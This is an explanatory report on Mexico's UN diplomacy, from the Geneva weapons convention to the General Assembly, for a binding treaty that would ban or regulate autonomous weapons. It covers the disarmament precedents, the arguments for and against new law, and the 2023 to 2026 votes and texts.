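# Mexico's UN diplomacy for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

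## The Geneva weapons convention and Mexico's disarmament record

An autonomous weapons system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have not settled the main question, whether international law needs new rules for them. Mexico wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, and in October 2026 it was one of seven states that formally proposed negotiations. Around 100 countries want binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The two camps also disagree about where states should negotiate any new law, and whether the Geneva forum can ever produce a treaty when a single government can block a decision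 there. In November 2026 the forum ordered two more years of work without deciding whether the result will be binding.

### The weapons and the existing law

UN documents usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS (SALAS in Spanish). These weapons predate the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, is a small drone with a warhead. Its crew programs a search area and launches it. The Harpy then circles for hours, scanning for radar signals, and dives onto the source when it detects one of the right type. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but no person chooses the particular radar that the drone destroys. Newer systems add cameras and image recognition. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a brief by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition for a treaty, cites Ukraine as a place where armed forces now deploy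 autonomous weapons.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs every weapon, and three of its rules come up often in the Geneva talks. Distinction means attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to do what is feasible to check the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

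Distinction is the easy rule for the Harpy to satisfy, since air-defence radars are military objects. But if the enemy parks its radar beside an apartment block an hour after the launch, a person watching could weigh the danger to residents against the value of destroying the radar, and abort. The drone can only match a radar signal, so its crew must have made that judgement in advance, for circumstances they could not see.

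### How the convention works

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980) is a framework treaty. Its main text contains general provisions on membership and meetings but bans no weapons, and states attach protocols to it that cover particular weapons. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and can decline the others, so coverage is uneven. According to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025), a list kept by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), 117 of the 128 High Contracting Parties (the states that have joined) had accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons by March 2025, but only 99 had accepted the one on explosive remnants of war.

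The convention has five protocols. Protocol I bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, and Protocol II restricts mines and booby traps. Protocol III prohibits incendiary attacks on civilians. Protocol IV, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind permanently. Protocol V, from 2003, covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war. The laser protocol is the most important precedent for autonomous weapons because, as UNODA points out, states agreed to it before anyone had used the weapon.

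The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years. In 2013 they called an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, the first of three held from 2014 to 2016. The 2016 review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of government delegations, open to all parties. Non-parties and NGOs also attend.

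The GGE's mandate determines what it may do, and delegates dispute its wording. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* tracks the changes. In 2018 and 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that IHL applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. In 2021 it could not agree on any recommendations. The review conference that December told it to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures", by consensus. Two years later the parties asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The word "instrument" was a gain for the states that want a treaty, but "without prejudging its nature" removed most of that gain by leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its final report under that mandate on 4 September 2026, as its Dutch chair told delegates in a United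 Nations transcript. None of these mandates included negotiating a treaty.

The reason is consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, explain that consensus requires only the absence of a formal objection, not unanimity, so a state can record its reservations about a text and still let it pass. The rule favours governments that are satisfied with existing law, because any one of them can block a new text by objecting, whereas a government that wants new law needs all 127 other parties to hold back their objections. Ebo and Prizeman, who both work at the UN disarmament office, add that one state's open objection can allow others that agree with it to stay silent.

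The consensus rule also covers procedure, so an objecting state can use up meeting time as well as block the outcome. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the GGE's agenda, claiming that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine kept its delegates from travelling. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), the dispute took up two of the meeting's five days, and the other three were spent in closed informal sessions. The parties' annual meeting in November 2024 also became informal, because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with limits on observers, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

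The consensus rule is hard to find in writing. Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, reviewed the texts for the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) and found the word "consensus" in neither the relevant article of the convention nor the rules of procedure. Under Article 8, protocols are adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted in 1980 without a vote. Some of those states opposed a strict consensus rule even then, but they went along because they had few objections to the text and did not think they were settling the question permanently. Caughley accepts that a new protocol needs consensus, but not that every lesser decision does.

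Article 8 also allows a majority of parties to start negotiations without consensus. Any party may propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who must ask all the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees (65 parties at today's membership), the Secretary-General convenes a conference open to all states. That conference would still have to adopt the protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, which is usually read to mean that a majority is not enough.

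Mexico has criticized the convention's reliance on consensus for years. When a few states blocked talks on incendiary weapons at the 2021 review conference, Mexico complained that they were "stripping the convention of its substance and relevance" (Human Rights Watch 2021). In October 2024 it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that consensus could no longer be an imperative, because states were using it as a "veto power". Ebo and Prizeman single Mexico out as particularly vocal on the point. Mexico's complaint has a long history, much of it spent looking for ways around the veto.

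### From Tlatelolco to the landmine treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 persuaded several Latin American governments to keep nuclear weapons out of the region. Mexico hosted the negotiations, and its diplomat Alfonso García Robles chaired the commission that drafted the treaty. States signed it in February 1967 in Tlatelolco, the district of Mexico City where the foreign ministry then stood. It was the first treaty to make a populated region free of nuclear weapons. García Robles shared the 1982 Nobel Peace Prize, largely for this work.

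The most useful part of the Treaty of Tlatelolco for later purposes is its clause on entry into force. Some governments wanted the treaty to take effect only after every state in the region had ratified it and the nuclear powers had promised to respect it, which would have let any one of these states delay it indefinitely. The drafters kept those conditions but allowed each state to waive them. Mexico ratified with a waiver in 1967, and others did the same. Argentina, Brazil and Chile came fully under the treaty only in 1994, and Cuba in 2002. By then it had been in force for decades among the states that wanted it.

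In 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened its rules on landmines but would not ban them, so Canada invited willing governments to write a ban outside the convention. They finished it in 1997, within about a year. Mexico belonged to the core group of states that pushed the negotiation through.

### Cluster munitions, 2006 to 2008

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode and lie there until somebody, often a child, picks them up. When the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) opened in November 2006, six parties (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden) had submitted a proposal to address these weapons. Their one-sentence proposal, which appears in Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* (2006), would have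 set up a group of governmental experts (GGE) to negotiate a binding treaty on the humanitarian problems they cause.

Support grew to 27 countries. With three days left, two rival texts appeared, which Fihn and Harrison describe in *WILPF report from the 2006 Review Conference*. The European Union proposed a group that would draw up recommendations, but its text did not mention negotiations, although 17 of the 27 supporters were EU members. Britain proposed a single expert meeting on how existing law applied to explosive remnants of war, with a focus on cluster munitions. The United States called the British text the only one it "could live with", and Australia, China, India, Japan and Russia also backed it. The conference adopted the British text on the last day because nothing else had consensus.

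Mexico could have blocked that decision. It said it did not want to block consensus as some others did, and asked the conference to note that it found the mandate inadequate. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008) mentions an unnamed delegation, almost certainly Mexico, that did not oppose the decision but "did not join the consensus" on humanitarian grounds.

Norway then announced that it would hold a conference in Oslo to start work on a ban outside the CCW. Mexico also spoke of taking the subject elsewhere. Most of the other sponsors were more cautious, and Ireland said that afternoon that it would keep seeking a treaty within the convention. The American delegation objected that only the CCW brought together the states that make and use these munitions and those that want to restrict them. Australia, which had wanted a negotiating mandate, similarly argued that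 a treaty had to include the major producers and users to do the most good.

The United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012) describes what followed. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 states committed themselves to a treaty by the end of 2008. A core group of Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See led the process and wrote the successive drafts. Sixty-seven states attended the next round in Lima, and 138 attended the one in Vienna. In Wellington in February 2008, 82 states signed a declaration committing them to negotiate a ban. Only states that subscribed to the declaration could take part in the final conference, though others could observe. Mexico City hosted a regional meeting that April to gather Latin American and Caribbean support. In Dublin on 30 May 2008, all 107 participating states adopted the Convention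 on Cluster Munitions by acclamation.

So the treaty's final text passed without a vote, as a CCW protocol would have to. But these talks were open to any state that accepted their purpose, so states that rejected it were not there to object.

Ninety-four states signed the convention in December 2008, and it took effect in August 2010. Disarmament Diplomacy noted that China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed out. The American warning of 2006 was correct to that extent, and as a consequence both armies in Ukraine have fired cluster munitions since 2022, including some supplied by the United States. But the process also changed the positions of governments that the CCW had not swayed. Britain, Japan and Australia, which had all favoured the minimal mandate in 2006, later joined the ban. Even the United States, which had prevented a negotiating mandate in 2006, asked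 for one in 2007 in reaction to the Oslo talks, according to Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW*.

By 2011 the chair's draft protocol in those belated CCW negotiations would largely have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. Austria, Mexico and Norway proposed their own draft, which was compatible with the 2008 convention. At that year's review conference 29 states declared that there was no consensus on the chair's text, according to Article 36's *Strong resistance to US-led effort to permit cluster bomb use*, and it failed. Mexico complains of the veto, but in this case it protected the 2008 convention, which Mexico had helped to write.

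### The nuclear ban and the recent withdrawals

On nuclear weapons, Mexico and its partners worked through the General Assembly, where states can vote. Three conferences on what a nuclear detonation would do to people came first, in Norway, Mexico and Austria. Mexico hosted the second in the state of Nayarit in February 2014, with 146 governments present. It closed the meeting with a chair's summary calling for a diplomatic process towards a binding instrument. Delegations could not weaken the summary because it did not need their approval.

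Mexico then co-sponsored the 2016 resolution that convened treaty negotiations. The conference's rules allowed voting, and in July 2017 it adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Mexico* records that Mexico ratified the treaty in 2018 and presided over its members' second meeting in 2023. Ebo and Prizeman observe that the members have so far taken every decision at these meetings by consensus, although their rules permit a vote. States that dislike the veto want the option to vote, though not necessarily to use it, because a delegation that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to compromise.

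No nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none has joined it. France told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2017 that the treaty would not lead to the dismantling of a single weapon, and on that narrow point it has been right so far. The criticism is harder to answer here than for the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which some governments that had those weapons did join.

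More recently, some member states have decided to leave the treaties, citing an old objection to agreements that bind only willing states. Lithuania, which had backed the 2006 proposal, left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. That summer, it also gave notice that it would leave the landmine treaty, as did Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland. All five border Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, and they argued that they could not give up weapons that a threatening neighbour was free to use.

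At the UN in October 2025, Mexico responded to the withdrawals in its *Intervención de México en el debate temático sobre armas convencionales* (2025). It deeply regretted them, without naming the countries, and called them "a dangerous precedent for international law". It argued that the supposed military usefulness of these weapons counted for far less than the long suffering they cause civilians. On autonomous weapons, Mexico said that the draft by the GGE's Dutch chair was a solid enough basis for an instrument, and that the instrument had to be legally binding.

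## Mexico's case for new law and the case against it

Mexico first called for a ban on autonomous weapons in April 2016, at the last of the three informal expert meetings, according to Stop Killer Robots' list of such calls. In 2021 Mexico, Brazil and Chile submitted a joint paper on elements for a binding instrument. That December, the three took turns delivering about twenty joint statements over five days of GGE meetings, according to the speaker lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). At the review conference a week later, Mexico delivered the trio's closing remarks and joined a statement by 16 mostly European states, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*.

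When the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views in 2024, Mexico filed its own reply on 24 May. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) includes that reply and a joint one from Mexico and 21 other Ibero-American countries. Mexico's *Contribución de México al informe del Secretario General*, a 2025 submission on military AI in general, repeats the main demands more briefly.

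### Four tests for a ban

Mexico wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that fail any of four tests. The distinction test would ban weapons that cannot tell military targets from civilian ones. The 2024 wording also covers fighters who are out of action through injury or surrender. This part is harder to meet because a camera may recognise a uniform or a rifle, but a soldier who has just surrendered is still wearing the same uniform.

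The proportionality test would ban weapons that cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Sensors can help estimate the harm, for instance by counting people near the target. The advantage is harder to judge because it depends on military plans, which a small drone cannot detect. Destroying one fuel truck may matter a great deal the night before an offensive and hardly at all a week later.

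Under the cancellation test, a weapon must have a mechanism to call off an attack once it is clear that the target is not military or has special protection, as hospitals do. Mexico would turn the attacker's existing duty of precaution into a design requirement, because a crew cannot cancel an attack if it cannot communicate with the weapon.

The suffering test would ban weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. This old rule protects soldiers, but it adds little for autonomous weapons because a warhead wounds in the same way whether a person or a computer chose the target.

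It is unclear whether a weapon has to pass these tests alone or together with the people who use it. If alone, almost every existing autonomous weapon fails on proportionality, and there is little left for the other half of Mexico's proposal, which is to regulate the weapons it does not ban. The 2024 reply points to the milder reading, because Mexico lists there what it means by meaningful human control:

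- limits on where and for how long the weapon operates
- approval by someone who understands the situation
- no change to the mission without human verification
- constant monitoring, with the ability to stop the weapon
- human decisions that are substantive and not just nominal

People who have all that can weigh proportionality themselves. But treaty drafters would have to choose between the two readings, and their choice would determine how many weapons now in service stay legal.

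In 2024, Mexico also asked for a ban on weapons that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. This goes further than the written law, which prohibits weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit.

### Judgement, blame and the word "responsible"

Mexico's main reason for these demands is that the legality of an attack depends on context. It argues that if nobody controls the weapon, technical indicators replace the qualitative judgement that the law requires.

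Mexico wants every autonomous weapon to operate within a chain of command, so that courts can trace a war crime to a person who made a decision. War crimes generally require some form of guilty intent, so if a weapon destroys a school bus through a recognition error that nobody foresaw, prosecutors may find no one to charge. Mexico accepts that a state would still answer for what its armed forces do, so the gap is mostly in punishing individuals. A malfunctioning guided missile can leave the same gap, though, and governments have not seen that as a reason for a treaty. The accountability argument is stronger for weapons that work as designed but still do things their users could not predict.

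Mexico also distrusts the phrase "responsible" military AI. The United States and the Netherlands have promoted it since 2023 through a political declaration and a series of summits, neither of which creates legal obligations. A government that endorses responsible use before any law defines it may seem to have accepted the weapons in principle. Mexico therefore insisted in its 2025 submission that, without clear international law, the word does not imply tacit acceptance of autonomous military systems. In Mexico's view, responsibility has to mean legality and accountability.

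### Whether existing law is enough

At the September 2026 preparatory meeting for the review conference, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions because international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, according to a machine transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about national practice. Canada had written in 2024 that it was unclear what gaps a treaty would fill, but 35 of the 58 official replies surveyed in Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), which also records Canada's view, clearly supported one.

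Sceptics have a good argument that new law is unnecessary. International humanitarian law (IHL) regulates what attackers do, whatever weapon they use. A commander who sends a weapon that cannot tell a bus from an army truck into a busy town is already breaking the law by launching an indiscriminate attack. General rules also stay applicable for longer than lists of banned weapons as technology changes.

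Mexico accepts that IHL applies and holds that meaningful human control is implicit in it, but argues that states still have to define the scope of that control and that without a treaty each country will set its own rules. Other governments' positions support this. Australia points out that IHL contains no express requirement of human control. Russia accepts human control but wants every state to choose its form. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Varella reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (2026). These governments are all interpreting the same law, so it can hardly be clear on the point that matters most. At the same session Pakistan argued that states should judge a safeguard by whether it meets present-day challenges rather than whether its wording already appears in IHL. The blinding laser protocol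 is a precedent for this, since governments could have left that weapon to the general rule on unnecessary suffering. A treaty might not resolve the disagreement, however, because the states with the loosest reading of the law are the least likely to join.

### Unsettled definitions and the claim of precision

For years states could not agree on what to regulate. Missile-defence systems have fired without human approval of each shot for decades, and several governments wanted to leave them out. India also says the technology is still changing quickly. In September 2026 it warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research, and asked for more time to deliberate.

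Mexico answered in 2024 that states did not need a definition to make progress. It wanted one that was neither so specific that it missed future weapons nor so vague that it left grey areas. It also wanted to drop the word "lethal", which it said had no basis in international law. The objection about definitions is much weaker now that the GGE has agreed on a working description, which it did in September 2026 and which the American delegation itself praised as flexible and clear. India's point about speed remains, but Mexico draws the opposite conclusion from it, telling the same meeting that the legal response has to move as fast as the technology.

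The claim that autonomy can make attacks more precise is harder for Mexico to answer. The United States made it in a 2018 working paper on the humanitarian benefits of these weapons, and Russia said in September 2026 that they could significantly reduce harm. An artillery battery that knows only roughly where an enemy gun is may shell the whole field, while a munition that can search for and recognise the gun needs only one small warhead. The munition can also wait for a clear view because it has no crew to protect.

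In reply, Mexico's 2025 submission lists several risks: unreliable systems, biased algorithms, poisoned training data and technical failures that escalate a conflict. Mexico concedes that AI can process far more information than people can. The list shows that these risks exist, but not whether people would do worse, which is what the American claim is about. Neither Russia nor Mexico offers figures on civilian deaths. Still, precision is an argument against banning all autonomous weapons, which Mexico is not proposing unless it means its proportionality test literally. New Zealand, which also wants a treaty, accepts that some autonomous weapons have legitimate military benefits and opposes a blanket ban.

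### The states in between

A sizeable group of states accepts that there should be new rules but does not insist on their legal form. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. Norway also sees a treaty as an aim of negotiations, but wants room for guidelines and other practical measures. France said it could support a negotiating mandate and would work on a different one if others objected. Japan wants rules that can win consensus. China wrote in 2024 that it would prohibit "unacceptable" systems on the model of the blinding laser protocol. An earlier Chinese paper had described these systems narrowly, for example as weapons that nobody can stop once launched, and few armies would want weapons that fit the description.

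Singapore gave the most careful reason for waiting. It called a binding treaty the "gold standard" but said a premature one would not deserve the name, because it would hardly be effective without the states best able to build these weapons. Mexico argued in 2024 that treaties bring a commitment and certainty that other instruments do not, and that only a treaty lets all states take part as equals. The point about commitment is reasonable, because a government can drop a political declaration without breaking any law, while leaving a treaty takes formal notice and attracts criticism, as Mexico's response to the landmine withdrawals showed. But letting all states take part as equals does not address Singapore's concern that the most capable ones would stay out.

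### What the Geneva group adopted in September 2026

The set of elements needed consensus, so it contains only what Russia, India, the United States and Mexico could all accept. It describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. Mexico thus failed to get lethality removed from the description. The chair softened this by stating on the record that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose.

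The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, while the adopted text refers to components "operating together". The chair said the meaning was essentially the same, but the legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In a modern network, a sensor that is not a weapon may pass data to one. Under the adopted wording, read literally, that sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon and need a legal review.

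The adopted text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law. Here "human" applies only to "judgment", which suits a government that will not accept "human control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegates were debating "context-appropriate human judgment and control" a year earlier. In her statement in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged delegates during the final session to attach "human" to both nouns. Italy noted that people may exercise this control directly or indirectly. Turkey put on record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control in every phase, whereas Mexico wants constant monitoring.

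Delegations disagree about what the text prohibits. France saw clear prohibitions in it, while Cuba complained that it lacked the two-tier approach of bans and regulations. Brazil said the wording had become weaker and no longer covered weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, although Brazil considers these already illegal. The International Committee of the Red Cross said the text recalled general rules of IHL without turning them into specific guidance. It had wanted bans on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people, but the text included neither. By this account, the set of elements repeats the law behind Mexico's four tests but does not ban any type of machine.

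Earlier drafts had gone further. Norway, Ireland, Brazil and Cuba between them regretted the loss of several safeguards:

- requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable
- legal reviews after a system has changed
- human authorisation of major changes to a weapon's mission or targets
- references to ethics

The Washington Post, relying on anonymous sources, reported that the United States and Russia forced the removal of key safeguards, including human review of targets selected by AI, according to IANS's summary in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The changes came in the last 15 hours of the talks, according to Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), which also draws on the Post. Austria publicly confirmed the timing, saying that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute,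 but did not name them. The American statement at the preparatory meeting fits the report in one respect, since it listed the review of modified systems among the subjects that needed more time.

Mexico said it would have liked firmer provisions on traceability, accountability, predictability, testing and bias, and a clearer definition of human judgement and control. On most of these points, it was asking for more than a restatement of IHL. Some of this survived in the text, which affirms that accountability cannot be transferred to a machine, includes measures against bias and, according to the chair, requires that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. But Turkey accepted the word "must" only as a reference to obligations that each state already has.

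### A loitering munition on a road

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition over a 20-kilometre stretch of road behind enemy lines. It circles for an hour and attacks any vehicle whose shape and heat match a stored profile of an armoured personnel carrier. Its operators know that enemy troops use the road, but not which vehicles will come. Some armies also use that type of carrier as an ambulance, with a red cross on its side.

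Existing law does not ban this munition in itself, but it does apply to the decision to launch it. The attack is probably lawful if the road crosses empty country and the operators have good grounds to expect only troop carriers, but probably unlawful if refugees are leaving a town by the same road.

Mexico's distinction test is a problem for the munition because its target profile separates carriers from cars but not troop carriers from ambulances. The munition also cannot weigh proportionality, though its operators might if they watch the road through its camera. It passes the cancellation test if they can call it off by radio, but an enemy could jam the radio, so it would also need to abort by default when it loses contact. It passes the test on unnecessary suffering because its warhead is ordinary. In practice, Mexico's tests would therefore work much like a design standard, banning the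 basic model but possibly allowing one with a better camera, a radio link and a default to abort.

The set of elements covers the munition. In a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair explains that a system counts if people give it a class of targets and it chooses within that class. A munition that could attack only a particular formation its operators had picked out would not be covered. But coverage leaves the result close to that under existing law. The operators chose the road and the hour, and they could plausibly say that they had indirectly exercised control and human judgment. They would have to understand the munition's likely effects, but the text no longer requires reliability, so it sets no standard for how often the target profile may mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier.

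### Armed drones and criminal groups in Mexico

Criminal groups in Michoacán and other Mexican states have dropped explosives from commercial drones since about 2020. Mexico does not mention these attacks in its 2025 submission, but it says it is imperative to prevent the spread and misuse of military AI, including by non-state actors. It also argues that the risks begin with design and development, which is a reason to regulate a weapon before anyone deploys it.

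A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most current attacks, because a person normally flies the drone by video and decides when to release the bomb. Even if the groups switched to drones that choose their own targets, IHL might not apply, because it covers only armed conflict and it is disputed whether the violence in Mexico qualifies. The government treats it as crime. The set of elements refers to the law applicable in armed conflict, so it would not help much. Mexico's own list of relevant law includes human rights law, which also applies to policing, and a treaty that built on human rights law could cover attacks outside war.

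The treaty would bind states, not criminal groups. It could oblige governments to make possession a crime, guard their stocks and control exports. The landmine treaty requires its members to punish people who lay mines, but criminal groups in Michoacán still plant improvised ones. Commercial drones and the software to guide them are at least as hard to keep from these groups. Export rules would do more against finished military products, such as a loitering munition that a cartel might otherwise buy abroad.

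## Building support in Latin America and the General Assembly

In Geneva, Russia or the United States can stop a treaty on autonomous weapons by objecting, however many governments Mexico persuades. Neither has that power in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on most texts before the full Assembly does. Of the 63 drafts the committee adopted in 2025, only 14 passed without a vote, according to the United Nations. The Assembly is also larger, with 193 members to the CCW's 128 parties. North Korea and Iran, a major maker of attack drones, belong to the Assembly but not to the CCW.

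The General Assembly cannot impose a treaty. Only Security Council resolutions are binding, as Computer Weekly points out, and most others serve to build agreement. But the Assembly can convene a conference to negotiate a treaty and let it make decisions by vote, as it did for the nuclear ban treaty. It can also take much smaller steps, such as collecting opinions, holding talks or urging another body to act.

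In October 2022, 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee. Stop Killer Robots describes the statement as the groundwork for the first resolution a year later. Between the statement and the resolution, Latin American governments organised among themselves.

### The Belén Communiqué

In February 2023 Costa Rica's government and a local organisation, FUNPADEM, held a two-day conference in San José, the first regional meeting of governments on autonomous weapons. Nearly every Latin American and Caribbean country sent representatives, and thirteen other countries observed, including the United States, Russia, Japan and Austria. More than 30 states adopted the closing document, the Belén Communiqué. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Just Security's account of the conference, is by Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch.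 Both campaign for a treaty, and Docherty spoke at the conference.

The signatories agreed to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument", with both prohibitions and regulations. This commitment is political and creates no legal duty, but it is much firmer than the two texts on military AI that the United States and the Netherlands had issued a week earlier, which accept the weapons as long as their users follow existing law. The communiqué also includes several of Mexico's arguments. It treats meaningful human control as essential for holding individuals and states responsible, and it cites human rights law alongside international humanitarian law.

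The communiqué is vague about where states should negotiate. It mentions the CCW and "other multilateral fora", so governments that still had hopes for Geneva could sign it alongside those that had given up. At the conference, Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed possible action in other forums, notably the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. Docherty and Wareham wanted to move negotiations out of the CCW altogether, arguing that like-minded states had negotiated earlier treaties elsewhere in 15 months or less. The communiqué also doesn't specify which weapons a treaty should ban, a question on which Mexico has its own four tests.

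### From Santo Domingo to Vienna

The demand reached heads of government a month later, at the Ibero-American summit in Santo Domingo in March 2023. The 22 member countries issued a special communiqué on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons, which also called for a binding instrument. The group includes Andorra and two NATO members, Spain and Portugal, so the regional position now had support within NATO. These summits produce many special communiqués, though, so this one is weak evidence that the 22 leaders had made the subject a priority. The more practical result came in 2024, when the same countries sent the UN Secretary-General a joint reply. Caribbean governments had meanwhile adopted their own declaration, and West African governments did the same in April 2024.

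Later that month Austria hosted a conference in Vienna called "Humanity at the Crossroads", with delegates from more than 140 states. It closed with a chair's summary in favour of an international legal instrument. Mexico had also closed its nuclear conference in Nayarit with a chair's summary ten years earlier. States could then endorse the Austrian summary, and Mexico told the UN in 2025 that it had done so.

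### 2023: a request for opinions

The Assembly asked for little in its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241. It stressed that governments urgently needed to address the problems these weapons raise, and it asked the Secretary-General to collect views from states and others and report back within a year. Mexico was among those that replied in 2024. A cross-regional group of states had drafted the resolution. Mexico says it promoted and co-sponsored both this resolution and the next one, which could mean that it was an original sponsor or that it added its name later.

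The First Committee approved the draft resolution on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the official record, *First Committee 28th meeting* (UN General Assembly, 2023). Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, and China, Israel, Iran and Turkey were among those abstaining. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Support fell mostly because ten fewer states took part than in the committee vote.

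The United States voted yes. It thought the Secretary-General's report could help the expert group in Geneva, but said the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument. It believed states first had to clarify how existing law applies, and it had proposed draft articles for this with six allies. Iran abstained partly because of the references to human rights and to regional events, which it thought did not belong in a global document.

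On 17 November, between the two votes, the CCW parties gave the GGE its mandate to work on elements of an instrument (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Pressure from the General Assembly may have helped, much as the Oslo talks on cluster munitions had moved the American position in 2007. But the American delegation had told the First Committee before the vote that it hoped for a strong mandate that month, so the resolution was probably not the only cause.

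### 2024: talks in New York

The GGE's lack of progress after years of deliberation frustrated many of the governments that replied to the Secretary-General, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The Assembly therefore ordered informal consultations in New York in 2025 in resolution 79/62. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) emphasised that these would be the first talks on the subject to include all states.

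The committee approved the resolution on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. On 2 December the full Assembly adopted it by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and India was no longer among the opponents.

Human Rights Watch (2024) welcomed the 166 votes as a record. But the rise from 152 is weak evidence of a change in opinion, because 184 states voted, compared with 167 the year before. In the committee, support had fallen by three votes, to 161. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, an online forum post, lists the five countries whose votes raised that total to 166: Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. The first four had already voted for the 2023 text in committee.

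Ninety-six states, about half the UN's membership, attended the consultations in May 2025. Because the meeting was informal, it could not take decisions on a treaty.

### 2025: back to the Geneva group

Mexico was one of 21 original sponsors of the third text, along with Austria, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, the Philippines, Switzerland and others, according to the United Nations draft of 14 October 2025. Nine more states and the State of Palestine signed on later, according to the United Nations library's entry for the draft. Of the 31 sponsors, 12 came from Latin America and the Caribbean. Most of the more than 30 states that had adopted the Belén Communiqué did not sponsor the resolution, although it asked for less than the communiqué did. Chile, which had written the 2021 joint paper with Mexico and Brazil, was one of the non-sponsors.

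In resolution 80/57, the Assembly called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The word "negotiations" was an advance, but the Assembly reduced its own role. It ordered no second round of consultations and only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges", without saying where. Its only decision about its own work was to put the subject on the next year's agenda. The preamble notes the Secretary-General's call for a binding treaty but does not endorse it.

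The sponsors also lost the draft's affirmation that international criminal law applies to autonomous weapons. The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2025), mentions humanitarian and human rights law but not criminal law, which Mexico counts among the relevant obligations. It also adds "lethal" to a sentence about weapons that nobody can use lawfully, although Mexico wanted to drop that word.

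The committee approved the draft on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations voting record. The United States joined Russia in voting no. Deference to the CCW had helped win American support in 2023 but did not secure it in 2025.

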